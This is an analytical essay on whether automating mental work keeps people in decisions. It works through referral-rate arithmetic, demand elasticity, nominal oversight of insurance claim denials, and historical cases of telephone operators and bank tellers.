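# Whether automating cognitive work keeps people in decisions or removes them

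## Counting jobs and counting decisions

Automating cognitive work means having machines do mental tasks that people used to do, such as connecting a telephone call, approving a loan or looking for a tumour in a scan. It began long before artificial intelligence. In some cases the number of people working around the automated task has grown, and in others the occupation has collapsed.

Most accounts of automation count jobs, but headcounts are a poor guide to who makes the decisions. An insurer could employ more claims staff than ever while its software settles nearly every claim, or it could cut the staff to a handful who still decide all the large ones. When a machine takes over part of a mental task, what determines whether the number of people employed around it grows or collapses? And as AI advances, will the same causes keep people in the decisions an economy depends on, or gradually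 remove them?

### Where a machine enters a decision

A technician on a computer help desk reads a user's complaint, works out what is wrong, picks a remedy and applies it. If the remedy fails, the user complains again and the technician repeats the process. This repeated cycle of gathering information, judging it, choosing, acting and checking the result is a decision loop. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides such work into four stages: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. Checking doesn't need a separate stage, because the result of one round is information for the next. Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and the level can differ between stages of the same system.

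Crowston and Bolici (2020) use a help desk as their running example in *Impacts of the Use of Machine Learning on Work Design*. If users file complaints through a website, a machine is involved in the first stage, but the technician still does the thinking. If software also reads the complaint and suggests a diagnosis, it is involved in the second stage too, and Crowston and Bolici call this decision support. In what they call blended decision making, the software chooses and applies the remedy for some complaints, perhaps those where its confidence is high, and leaves the rest to the technician. Under full automation, it handles every complaint, while a person sets its parameters, monitors its performance and perhaps intervenes.

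A person can have one of four roles in making decisions. They may decide each case, with or without a machine's advice, or handle only the cases that the machine refers. They may instead be a monitor, who watches the flow of cases and steps in when something looks wrong, or a rule-setter, who fixes the criteria in advance and never sees a case. People in all four roles might have the same job title.

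A machine's ability does not determine which of these places a person gets. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) make this point about AI agents, software that takes actions on a user's behalf. They rank five roles for the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver down to observer, and argue that a developer can choose among them for the same agent with the same tools. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. This argument is correct but incomplete, because the people who choose have motives and the work sometimes leaves them little choice. In *Impacts of Machine Learning on Work*, Crowston and Bolici list higher productivity, lower costs and labour shortages among the reasons why managers substitute machines for people. They also note that card-fraud detection has to be automatic because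 of the volume of transactions and the speed that each decision requires.

### The same labour, a tenth of the decisions

Two terms make the difference between jobs and decisions measurable. The human share of decisions is the fraction of individual decisions that a person makes or could realistically change. The referral rate is the fraction of cases that an automated system passes to a person. The labour that goes into deciding cases then follows from simple multiplication:

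human labour = number of decisions × referral rate × minutes per referred case

Suppose an office decides one million cases a year by hand, at 10 minutes each. That takes 10 million minutes, or roughly a hundred full-time jobs. The office then installs a system that decides 90% of cases and refers the rest to staff. The referred cases are harder and take 20 minutes each. The service also becomes cheaper, and volume grows to five million cases a year. Staff now handle 500,000 cases, which again takes 10 million minutes. Staffing is unchanged, but the share of cases decided by people has fallen from 100% to 10%.

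| | Decisions | Referral rate | Minutes per referred case | Human labour, in minutes | Human share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People decide every case | 1 million | 100% | 10 | 10 million | 100% |
| Machine refers a tenth; volume up fivefold | 5 million | 10% | 20 | 10 million | 10% |
| Same machine; volume only doubles | 2 million | 10% | 20 | 4 million | 10% |
| Same machine; volume up tenfold | 10 million | 10% | 20 | 20 million | 10% |

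The last two rows use the same machine with different volumes. Employment falls by 60% in one and doubles in the other, but the human share stays at 10% in both because volume affects only the number of jobs. Job growth after automation, which people often cite as reassurance, is therefore compatible with almost any human share of decisions.

The identity leaves out monitors and rule-setters, whose hours do not rise in proportion to the number of cases. It also leaves out everyone who builds, sells or repairs the system. A full count of jobs has to add these people separately.

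### When a person only signs

The referral rate equals the human share only if the person who receives a case really decides it. Under nominal oversight, a person formally approves the machine's output but almost never changes it, so the referral rate may be 100% even though the human share is close to zero.

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, built a system that let its doctors reject a claim on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. ProPublica, a news organisation, reviewed the company's internal records with The Capitol Forum and found that the doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. By the identity, that is about 100 hours of labour in total; at ten minutes a case it would have been 50,000. Cigna answered that the process pays providers quickly and gives its medical directors time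 for more complex reviews. Maya Miller, who worked on the investigation, told OPB, a public broadcaster, that the system does automatically approve some claims, but that the reporting concerned the batch it denies. Even if Cigna is right about the time saved, the doctors' oversight of these denials was nominal, because they didn't open the files and nobody could weigh one in 1.2 seconds anyway.

Minutes per case is thus a useful warning sign, though a slow reviewer can also approve decisions without scrutinizing them. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, proposes a firmer legal test in its draft guidance on automated decisions, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Human involvement must be active and "not just a token gesture". The reviewer should look at the decision before it takes effect, understand the system's logic and limits, consider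 the relevant data, and have both the authority and the discretion to change the outcome. The test applies to every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks fail it because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement.

It is harder to classify people who set the rules as involved in the decisions or not. The guidance does not count designing or building a system as meaningful involvement, since that happens long before any real case. But the ICO also describes a business that decides in advance which payment cards to accept. A person made that decision, and the machine at the till only applies it. The distinction is between a simple rule, whose author could say beforehand how any case would come out, and a system that evaluates people, such as one that scores would-be tenants on their payment behaviour and ratings from past landlords.

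If we count individual decisions, the rule-setter makes none in either situation. That seems too low for the payment cards, since one person who controls a threshold may have more influence than a thousand clerks, and this is a weakness of the measure. Zero is closer to the truth for the tenant scores, because the rule-setter can seldom predict how the system will score a particular applicant.

### How cheaper work can employ more people

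In the worked example, the jobs depended on a fivefold increase in the number of cases. Such growth usually comes from a lower price. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, a review of the economic literature, separates two effects. The displacement effect is the loss of workers' tasks to machines. The productivity effect is the lower cost of the product, which helps workers if customers buy more. How much more they buy depends on demand elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent.

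The two effects fit into one formula. Take a service that costs 1 per unit, and let labour make up a share θ of that cost. Automation saves a fraction s of the labour in each unit and, to keep things simple, costs nothing itself. The cost per unit falls to 1 − θs. If the whole saving reaches the price and the elasticity is a constant ε, customers buy (1 − θs)^(−ε) times as much as before. Each unit needs only 1 − s times the old labour. Multiplying the two gives the factor by which employment changes:

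employment multiplier = (1 − s)(1 − θs)^(−ε)

If automation saves 40% of the labour (s = 0.4) in a service where labour is half the cost (θ = 0.5), the price falls by 20%. At a demand elasticity of 1, customers buy 25% more, but each purchase needs 40% less labour, so employment falls by 25%. Employment is unchanged at an elasticity near 2.3. At an elasticity of 3, purchases almost double and employment rises by about 17%.

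The break-even elasticity rises as automation deepens. If labour is still half the cost, a machine that saves 90% of the labour requires an elasticity of almost 3.9 to keep employment level. The price can't fall below the non-labour half of the original cost, so further automation gives customers less and less reason to buy more, even as the labour in each unit approaches zero. In the office with five million cases, which falls in between, labour per case fell from 10 minutes to an average of 2, a saving of 80%. If labour was half its cost, the office needed an elasticity a little above 3 to keep its staff.

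The outcome here depends on whether the saving lowers the price. If a monopolist keeps it as profit, sales do not rise and employment in the example drops by 40%. Restrepo reports that firms that adopt automation tend to gain sales and employment relative to their competitors, but warns that this does not show the aggregate effect. An adopter can grow at the expense of its rivals, so finding out what happens to an occupation requires counting jobs across the whole industry.

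### Two centuries of cloth, steel and cars

The main historical evidence that elasticity determines the outcome comes from manufacturing. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2017) assembled long data series for three American industries: cotton cloth from the early nineteenth century, steel from 1860 and motor vehicles from 1910. Output is measured in yards of cloth, tons of raw steel, and numbers of cars and trucks. Consumption per head is output plus net imports, divided by population. Productivity, measured as output per hour of production work, rose throughout all three series, by 2.9% a year in cotton, 2.4% in steel and 1.4% in vehicles.

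As labour-saving technology spread through industries such as textiles and steel, employment in them rose for decades and then fell, a pattern economists call an inverted U. During the nineteenth century a worker's hourly output of cotton cloth grew nearly 30-fold, but Americans' consumption of it grew 100-fold, so making cloth took roughly three times as much labour at the end of the century as at the beginning. In 1958 the United States still had more than 300,000 production workers in broadwoven textiles and more than 500,000 in primary steel. By 2011 those numbers had fallen to 16,000 and 100,000.

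Bessen explains the turn by a change in demand. His estimates of elasticity for the first and last years of each sample are these:

| | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Motor vehicles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

According to Bessen, the average adult in the early nineteenth century had one set of clothing. When machines made cloth cheaper, people bought much more of it. By the middle of the twentieth century, most closets were full and people were also using cloth for curtains and upholstery. Prices kept falling, but hardly anyone bought more cloth as a result.

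In the model behind this, every buyer has many possible uses for cloth, some worth more than others, and buys cloth for each use worth more than the price. When the price is high, people buy cloth only for the most valuable uses, so a price cut adds many new uses relative to those few. When the price is low, few uses remain to add. If the values of the uses were spread evenly from zero to some maximum, elasticity would be above 1 while the price was above half that maximum, and below 1 once the price fell further. Bessen proves that with normal, lognormal and exponential distributions, elasticity also falls from above 1 to below 1 as the price drops, and fits the lognormal to the data.

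In this model labour is the only cost, so θ equals 1 and the break-even elasticity is exactly 1. Making real cloth also requires cotton and looms, but leaving them out matters less than it might because Bessen estimates how consumption responded to labour productivity itself. Employment per head of population rises whenever consumption grows faster than productivity, whatever share of the cost wages make up. There is also some direct evidence that higher productivity raised consumption by lowering prices. The ratio of wages to prices moved closely with productivity, with a correlation of 0.98 for textiles and 0.88 for steel.

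Elasticity of demand determines whether employment rises or falls, and productivity growth determines only how fast, so the pace of technical change matters less than people tend to think. Where demand is elastic, employment grows faster when automation is quicker.

Between 1950 and 2011, American textiles lost 334,000 production jobs. In the model, productivity growing faster than demand explains 71% of that loss and 80% of the loss in steel. After 1995, however, the model explains only about a third of the textile losses. By then, imported clothes made from foreign cloth had undercut the American clothing makers who bought American cloth. Bessen's consumption figures leave out that foreign cloth, so the elasticity estimates for cotton stop in 1995.

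Three manufactured goods are also a narrow base for claims about mental work. Bessen came closer to mental work when he compared industries by their employees' use of computers from 1984 to 2007. In manufacturing, where demand was presumably close to saturation, computer use was associated with job losses of about 3% a year on average. In other industries it was associated with about 1% faster job growth. The pattern fits the theory, but Bessen assumed, rather than measured, the difference in elasticity between the two groups. All of this evidence is about the number of jobs, not about who made decisions.

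### Partial automation and its limits

Lower prices can increase employment only if making the product still requires people. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), an occupation grows when its tasks become cheaper if demand for its work is price-elastic and technology cannot easily replace the human skills that remain. Bessen (2018) writes in *AI and Jobs* that once machines replace people completely, demand no longer affects employment.

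Complete automation of a job has historically been rare. Partial automation, in which a machine does some of the tasks and people do the rest, has been the norm, and the best-known example is the bank teller after the cash machine. Bessen traced what had become of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census by 2010. Most still existed in some form. Some had disappeared because customers stopped wanting the service, like boardinghouse keepers, or because a different technology made it obsolete, like telegraph operators. Bessen could attribute only one disappearance, that of elevator operators, largely to automation.

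The count is striking, but an occupation is a coarse unit. The US Department of Labor's database lists sixteen tasks for help-desk technicians alone. Software can take over one of those tasks entirely, such as resetting passwords, and the occupation will still appear in the census. So a partly automated job may well include decisions that people no longer make. Bessen also limited the forecast for AI to the following 10 or 20 years, because markets may saturate and AI may come to replace many more occupations outright. Bessen expected automation to stay partial during that time because the AI of 2018 failed at many of the tasks that people do. Economists use models of bottleneck tasks, which limit the output of a whole process, to study how much the remaining tasks are worth when machines do nearly everything else.

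*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which firms can hire AI workers as well as people, and varies only the elasticity of demand. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5, by 0.7 points at 4 and by 0.3 at 8, since growing firms put the AI workers into new positions and leave most people in their old ones. AI ends up doing about a third of the work whether the elasticity is low or high, so the rise in unemployment doesn't show how much of the work AI does. A simulation proves nothing about actual firms, and a share of the work is not quite a share of the decisions. But the results suggest tracking hiring as well as layoffs in real occupations. At the low elasticity, 21.6 fewer people have work, 13.0 because of hiring that never takes place and 8.6 because of layoffs, so counting only layoffs would miss most of the loss.

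## Telephone operators and automatic switching

Telephone operators lost work because companies laid them off and stopped hiring new ones. In 1920 AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, was the largest employer in the United States, and over half of its workers were operators. They mainly connected calls by hand, and machines eventually took over that task completely for local calls.

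### Four seconds to connect a call

In the 1910s, picking up a telephone lit a lamp on a switchboard at the local exchange. An operator at an "A" board answered and asked for the number. Sometimes she could complete the call herself by plugging in a cord, but usually she passed it to a "B" operator, who rang the other telephone and made the connection. The A operator also monitored the call, timed it and wrote the ticket for the bill. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) reports that at busy times an A operator might connect 200 to 300 calls an hour and a B operator 800 to 1,000, or about one every four seconds.

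Together, the operators handled the whole decision loop for every call. They found out whom the caller wanted, worked out which exchange and line to use, picked a path, plugged in the cords and checked the result. They had little discretion, since the caller had already chosen whom to ring, but they controlled the connection. By one unproven account, Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented the automatic switch in 1889 because the local operator was married to a competitor and diverted Strowger's calls.

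In the dial version of Strowger's system, each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses to the exchange. The pulses moved selectors one after another until a circuit joined the two telephones. The caller found the number, dialed it, and tried again if the wrong person answered. The engineers who designed the switches were rule-setters and could say beforehand where any number would lead.

For dialled local calls, automatic switching replaced all the routing decisions that operators had made. Callers still chose whom to call, but they no longer had to trust an operator to connect them. Removing people from a decision process can therefore give its customers more control.

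### Ninety years from invention to the last exchange

AT&T opened its first dial exchange in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919, thirty years after automatic switching was invented. It replaced the last manual exchange in June 1978, on Santa Catalina Island off California, which had about 2,000 inhabitants. Part of the early delay was technical. In AT&T's trials in the early 1900s, automatic equipment neither saved much money nor improved the service, and it did not match the operators' speed and accuracy until about 1917. But technical progress alone doesn't explain why the change took ninety years, and Feigenbaum and Gross point to how the business was organized and to the economics of small towns.

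Almost everything else in the telephone business depended on the operators. They timed calls for billing, helped callers who didn't know a number, and were the main variable cost in a service whose prices needed regulators' approval. Telephones had no dials. In large cities callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, and a dial with only numbers couldn't transmit a name. AT&T added letters to the dial so that callers could enter a short code for the exchange. The company also had to print new directories and teach the public to dial, through newspapers, radio, film previews and demonstrations. Some customers resented having to do the work.

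Feigenbaum and Gross built a model of how such links can block automation that looks profitable on its own. As an illustration, an activity such as billing might start from a cost of 1 and involve two tasks, switching and a task of its own. Automating either task saves 0.15, and having both tasks manual or both automatic saves 0.20. With both manual, the activity costs 0.80. Automating only the switching raises the cost to 0.85, because the company saves 0.15 but loses the 0.20 saving from matching. Automating both cuts the cost to 0.50, but the company must then pay for new equipment in every activity that uses switching. It may reasonably keep its operators until the machines become much better or cheaper, and then change everything at once.

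The model assumes a benefit from matching and doesn't measure it. Still, the census shows that dial switching affected jobs beyond the switchboard. In cities that adopted it, telephone companies employed more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers, fewer electricians, and about 13 fewer workers for each manager.

The economics of small towns mattered more after 1919. A network with N subscribers has N(N − 1)/2 possible connections, so one with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion. Feigenbaum and Gross assume that the cost of manual switching rises with the number of possible connections. If so, a city with ten times as many subscribers saves about a hundred times as much by automating. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in their sample had at least some dial service, compared with 31% of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7% of those ranked below 500.

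That assumption is probably too strong. Operators connected actual calls, not possible ones, and the industry's employees per million calls fell from 15.5 in 1902 to 12.0 in 1917, before AT&T had a dial exchange. Large cities would also have automated first if the equipment simply had a high fixed cost. But AT&T's records describe manual switching as increasingly complex in large cities, and operators as scarce. In a 1930 memo, AT&T warned that if growth continued, it would in a few years need most of the young women in American cities.

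Monopoly may also explain the delay, since AT&T had few competitors to hurry it. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulation rewarded investment in equipment, because AT&T could use that investment to justify higher prices. They add that the change took just as long abroad, from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia. The foreign comparison is weak evidence against the monopoly explanation, because state-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries.

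### The operators and the generation after them

Because dial service spread slowly, researchers could measure its effect on workers. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used company records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages to date the change in each city. They focused on 2,845 cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920, 261 of which had switched to dial by 1940. Preparations took two or three years, but the switch itself took minutes and usually covered the whole city.

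The study compares each city before and after it adopted automatic switching with cities that had not yet done so, and allows for different trends in larger and smaller places. The timing was close to accidental in some cases. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its operators until 1939.

After a city changed over to automatic switching, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80% and did not recover. These jobs had been about 2% of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women in those cities. A much larger share of these women lost a possible first job, because up to 40% of operators left each year and the exchanges had been constantly hiring. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the change may have closed off an entry-level job for 10% to 15% of the women in the most affected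 generations.

Feigenbaum and Gross traced women who were already working as operators from one census to the next to find out what happened to them. Most women changed their surnames when they married, so the researchers used family trees from FamilySearch, a genealogy website whose users link their ancestors to census records. They followed about 27,000 operators over ten years and compared them with working women of similar age and family situation from the same neighbourhoods.

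Operators whose city changed to dial were 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone-company operators ten years later, a drop of about a third from the rate at which they would otherwise have stayed. The drop was larger among those over 25, who were more likely to have made the job a career, and about 7 points fewer of them were working at all. Women who still worked were in occupations that paid about 5% less, based on women's median earnings in each occupation in 1940, and were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

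Younger women entering the labour market did better. Among white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the share in work changed by only 0.03 percentage points, while the share working as operators fell by 0.66. The estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to +0.9, so it doesn't quite rule out a fall in employment as large as the loss of operator jobs. But other occupations clearly grew:

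| Change in share of working women, in percentage points | Aged 16–20 | Aged 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Restaurant workers | +1.20 | +0.44 |

Secretarial work paid about as well as the switchboard and restaurant work paid less, so the youngest women did somewhat worse than those in their early twenties. (The secretarial gain for the younger group is also too uncertain to distinguish from zero.)

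Most of the new secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries or typists before. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that employers such as doctors and lawyers may have wanted stenographers all along but could not compete with the telephone company for them. In an earlier draft of *Answering the Call of Automation* (2020), they also found more newspaper advertisements for secretarial and restaurant jobs after changeovers. Young women's wages did not clearly fall, though the data are too sparse to rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

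This recovery needed a healthy economy. In the cities where the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment fell after the change to dial. The recovery also depended on which women AT&T hired. The company did not hire Black operators until after 1940, and the white women it hired may have had a wider choice of other jobs than most. None of the new jobs involved connecting calls, so the recovery in employment did not restore people's role in those decisions.

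### Why more calls did not save the job

Americans made 5 billion telephone calls in 1902 and almost 34 billion in 1937. Growth on that scale had increased employment in cloth and steel for decades, and it did the same for operators while they connected every call. But once callers could dial local calls themselves, those calls needed no operator, however many there were.

Some of the operators' other work remained, such as long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. AT&T's engineers therefore expected dial service to cut the number of operators needed by 70% to 80%, not 100%. To keep the same number of operators employed, the number of calls would have had to grow to between three and five times its earlier level. It grew by 36% from 1922 to 1937, the main period of change before the Second World War.

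Telephone prices did not fall when cities changed to dial. AT&T typically asked regulators for higher rates, citing the cost of the equipment. Automation therefore could not increase demand through lower prices, the productivity effect that raised employment in Bessen's cotton mills. Demand was growing anyway as more people got telephones, but this growth threatened operators' jobs, because manual switching was expensive in a large network and that made the machine worth buying.

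Customers took over the remaining work on a local call by dialling it themselves. This takes a few seconds and is unpaid, so employment figures don't include it. They also leave out the work of elevator passengers who press their own buttons and bank customers who serve themselves. Because new subscribers dialled their own calls, the network could grow without running short of people to dial.

The total number of operators fell much later than the share of decisions made by people. By 1940, 60% of the telephones in AT&T's system had dials, but telephone companies employed 153,000 operators, down from 182,000 in 1930 but up from 135,000 in 1920. Another 41,000 worked at private switchboards in places such as offices and hotels, up from 6,000 in 1920. The telephone companies' operators were also older than before, because the work that remained was more complex and called for experience.

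ETHW's *Telephone Operators*, an article in an online history of engineering, reports that the number of AT&T operators peaked at more than 350,000 in the late 1940s. That figure may not be comparable with the census counts, but a late peak is plausible because wartime copper shortages had halted the installation of new dial equipment. If the article is right, the number of operators peaked about thirty years after AT&T opened its first dial exchange, when machines were probably already connecting most local calls.

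## Bank tellers, cash machines and mobile banking

Cash machines and dial telephones both let customers do for themselves what workers had done for them. When a city changed to dial, most of its young operators' jobs disappeared at once. But American banks employed slightly more tellers in 2010 than in 1980, and economists often cite this as evidence that a machine can take over a job's main task without eliminating the job. Teller employment has since fallen steeply as customers moved to mobile banking.

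A cash machine, or ATM, reads an account number from a card, checks the balance with the bank's central computers, and pays out cash or takes a deposit. The first one in the United States appeared in 1969, according to Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* (2019). In 1977 Citibank invested $50 million in installing them across its branches, but most customers at one branch in Queens preferred to queue for a teller. Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, puts the cost of a transaction at 27 cents by machine and $1.07 by teller. By 2000 there were 1,135 machines per million Americans, up from 31 in 1975.

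### Fewer tellers in each branch, more branches

Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, gives the standard explanation of why tellers kept their jobs. Cash machines made a branch cheaper to run, because the average urban branch needed 13 tellers in 2004 instead of the 20 it had needed in 1988. Banks were competing for customers and responded by opening more branches, 43% more in urban areas. Multiplying the two changes gives the effect on urban tellers:

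tellers in 2004 ÷ tellers in 1988 = (13 ÷ 20) × 1.43 ≈ 0.93

By these figures, urban branches employed about 7% fewer tellers at the end of the period than at the start. Banks would have needed 54% more branches to keep the number of tellers level. According to an article published by the World Economic Forum (2016), elastic demand for branches offset the lost teller jobs. Demand may well have been elastic, but in the cities it wasn't elastic enough to make up for the tellers that each branch no longer needed.

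The national total nevertheless did not fall. MIT IDE (2016), a brief from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, gives about 500,000 tellers in 1980 and 550,000 in 2010, though they made up a smaller share of all American workers in 2010. Any growth must have come from outside the urban branches or from other years. *Automated Teller Machine*, a case study from the University of Michigan's Ford School, puts the number at just under 300,000 in 1970. If that count is comparable, the number of tellers grew fastest in the 1970s, when there were few machines. It also rose by 15% between 2002 and 2007, when banks had already installed most of their machines. The US government's survey of employers counted 526,750 tellers in *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* and 607,960 in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007*.

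### Why banks wanted more branches

Cheaper staffing was only one reason to open a branch. Many states relaxed their limits on branches during the 1980s and 1990s (Conversable Economist, *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers*, 2015), and the Riegle-Neal Act of 1994 removed many of the restrictions on branching across state lines. Chace, in *The ATM automation meme*, follows the finance writer Erik Sherman in attributing the growth in branches mainly to the Act, since most of that growth came afterwards. But banks also began to install cash machines much faster in the mid-1990s, so the timing fits either explanation.

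Chace also points to Britain, where employment in retail banks stayed near 350,000 between 1997 and 2013. This comparison doesn't help much, because the figure covers all bank staff, not just tellers, and American teller employment was also roughly steady.

The Cleveland Fed's *Where Have All the Tellers Gone?* (1997) provides better evidence. It reports that American banks had cut their workforce considerably over the preceding decade, even though their business was growing strongly. Cash machines were spreading throughout that decade, most of which falls within Bessen's period, but banks could not yet branch freely across state lines. The figures cover all bank staff, not just tellers, but they are still hard to reconcile with the idea that cheaper branches alone were enough to sustain employment. More likely, deregulation let banks open branches they already wanted, and the machines let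 them staff those branches with fewer people.

Banks also found other work for their tellers. Bessen argues that as machines took over handling cash, skill in dealing with people became more important, especially with small businesses, whose needs a machine often can't meet. Tellers who knew their customers could interest them in credit cards, loans and investments, which earned the bank more than cashing cheques did. The machines complemented this part of the job by freeing tellers to do it. Bessen doesn't estimate how many jobs this selling saved.

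### Two official counts of the decline

Oks reports 332,000 full-time tellers in 2010, 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022, a fall of 51% in twelve years. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 352,440 teller jobs in its May 2022 survey of employers, more than twice Oks's figure for that year. Oks's figures match the FRED series *Employed full time*, which comes from the bureau's survey of households and includes only full-time employees. The employer survey also counts part-time jobs.

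Part-time work probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the bureau also reports that most tellers work full time. The household survey relies on people's own descriptions of their jobs, and someone a bank lists as a teller may answer "banker" or "customer service". The survey also includes few tellers, so its estimates vary a lot from year to year. They fell by 15% between 2010 and 2011 and rose by 15% between 2017 and 2018.

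The employer survey is the better guide to the total number of tellers. It recorded 544,150 in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 423,570 in May 2020 and 339,200 in 2025, its latest figure.

| | Teller jobs, from employers | Average yearly change since the row above | Full-time tellers, from households |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 607,960 | | 342,000 |
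| 2011 | 544,150 | −16,000 | 283,000 |
| 2020 | 423,570 | −13,400 | 225,000 |
| 2022 | 352,440 | −35,600 | 164,000 |
| 2025 | 339,200 | −4,400 | 183,000 |

Employers have cut 44% of the teller jobs they had in 2007. The decline has nearly stopped. CU Times (2024), a trade publication for credit unions, reported 340,820 tellers in May 2023, and the number was almost the same two years later. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that it will fall another 13%, to 294,500, by 2035.

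US Vice President J. D. Vance told an interviewer that there are more tellers today than when the ATM was created. Oks replies that there are far fewer. Which of them is right depends on the count used. There are far fewer tellers than in 1980, but the 339,200 tellers of 2025 slightly outnumber the Ford School's figure for 1970, a year after the first American ATM. The US population has grown by about two-thirds since 1970, so there are now many fewer tellers per customer.

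### When customers stopped visiting

Oks attributes the different outcomes to what each technology replaced. The cash machine replaced some tasks inside a branch, but customers still came in to ask questions and buy products, so banks moved tellers to that work. Mobile banking replaced the visit itself. When a customer deposits a cheque by photographing it, the teller loses both the deposit and the chance to sell that customer something. Oks concludes that machines rarely displace workers while a service is still organized in the old way, because that way was built around people and keeps creating work for them. Workers lose their jobs when a new way of organizing the service makes that work unnecessary.

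The decline in bank branches largely supports this. The number of commercial bank branches per person peaked in 2009 and has since fallen by nearly 30%. Most of the decline was in wealthier areas, where people were more likely to adopt digital banking early. According to Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, the share of customers who named the branch as their main way of banking fell from 36% in 2007 to 9% in 2025.

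The same survey figures weaken the case that the iPhone in particular caused the move away from branches, because almost two-thirds of customers already did most of their banking outside a branch when Apple launched it in 2007. Online banking dates from the 1990s, and a federal law of 2000 gave electronic signatures the same force as handwritten ones. The phone sped up a change that other technologies and the law had begun.

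Branch closures explain only part of the job losses. The number of branches per person fell by nearly 30%, which means the total number fell by a little over a fifth after allowing for population growth. Teller jobs fell by 38% between 2011 and 2025, so the average surviving branch has roughly a fifth fewer tellers. Some of that reduction must come from fewer visits, but machines that take over tasks probably contributed too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects such machines to reduce teller jobs in future. Its examples are video kiosks, through which one teller can serve customers at several branches, and improved cash machines that issue debit cards and detect counterfeit notes. Automating tasks can therefore reduce teller employment once banks stop opening new branches where those tellers could work.

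In *This Is Why You're Drowning in Busywork*, the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) argues that the smartphone "replaced the bank teller with you", much as the washing machine replaced the laundress. In the nineteenth century, even families who cooked and sewed for themselves paid laundresses to wash their clothes. The washing machine ended the occupation, but customers then did the washing at home, unpaid, and washed more often. As with dialling, nobody records the hours customers spend doing their own banking.

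This describes mobile banking well, but it doesn't explain when tellers lost their jobs. Customers began serving themselves at cash machines in the 1970s, and the number of tellers held up for thirty years. Tellers lost their jobs to self-service only when it covered nearly every routine errand and banks no longer wanted more branches. The comparison with laundry also exaggerates the burden on customers. Someone who photographs a cheque at home does a little of the teller's work but saves a trip and a wait in line, and Frey accepts that such self-service often makes life more efficient.

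All three writers apply the tellers' history to AI. Schickling, chief economist at the investment company Vanguard, thinks that language models are still in an "ATM phase", in which they automate tasks but leave the structure of work intact. Oks likewise expects AI to displace few workers while companies fit it into existing jobs, but many more once firms are built around it. Oks sees no clear reason for such firms to involve people at all. Frey expects self-service to spread to work that once took years of training, such as law and medicine. One occupation is weak evidence for any of these forecasts, but the tellers' history does show that a long period of stable employment is poor evidence that a job is safe, because teller numbers were still rising in the mid-2000s, shortly before their long decline.

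### The financial crisis, mergers and the pandemic

Oks rules out the 2008 financial crisis as an explanation for the loss of teller jobs because the number of full-time tellers was about the same in 2010 as in 2007. But the employer survey shows that banks cut 64,000 teller jobs between May 2007 and May 2011, nearly a quarter of the total loss up to 2025, and mobile banking was too new to explain most of that. The crisis probably accounts for some of these early losses, but it can't explain why employers cut another 120,000 jobs by 2020, long after the banks had recovered.

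Mergers are harder to rule out. When two banks merge, they often close branches that are near each other, which would reduce the number of tellers even without mobile banking. Oks cites Bank of America, which cut its staff from 288,000 in 2010 to 204,000 in 2018 and closed about 40% of its branches between 2008 and 2025. But the bank had bought the mortgage lender Countrywide and the brokerage Merrill Lynch during the financial crisis, so some of the staff cuts may have resulted from those purchases. However, American banks also merged in large numbers during the 1990s, when the number of branches was growing. Mergers gave banks branches to close, and mobile banking made them less likely to lose customers by doing so.

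About two-thirds of the teller jobs lost since 2007 had gone by May 2020, but the pandemic clearly sped up the decline. Between May 2020 and May 2022, teller jobs disappeared at more than two and a half times the yearly rate of the previous nine years. Banks didn't rehire tellers when customers could return, which suggests that temporary closures weren't the only reason and that many customers had changed their habits for good.

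### How little a teller decided

Before cashing a cheque, a teller verifies the customer's identity and checks that the account holds enough money. Peirce College's published task list also includes checking the signature. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the rest of the job is largely counting cash, recording transactions and answering questions about accounts. Tellers may recommend a loan, but they refer anyone interested to a colleague. Head tellers handle harder problems, such as errors in an account.

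Most decisions about withdrawals follow rules the bank sets in advance. The customer chooses how much to withdraw, and the teller pays if the customer proves their identity and has enough money in the account. A cash machine makes the same two checks with a card, a code and a central computer. No teller approved the withdrawals made at machines, so tellers made a smaller share of these decisions even though the number of tellers held steady. Most customers would have received the same answer from a teller.

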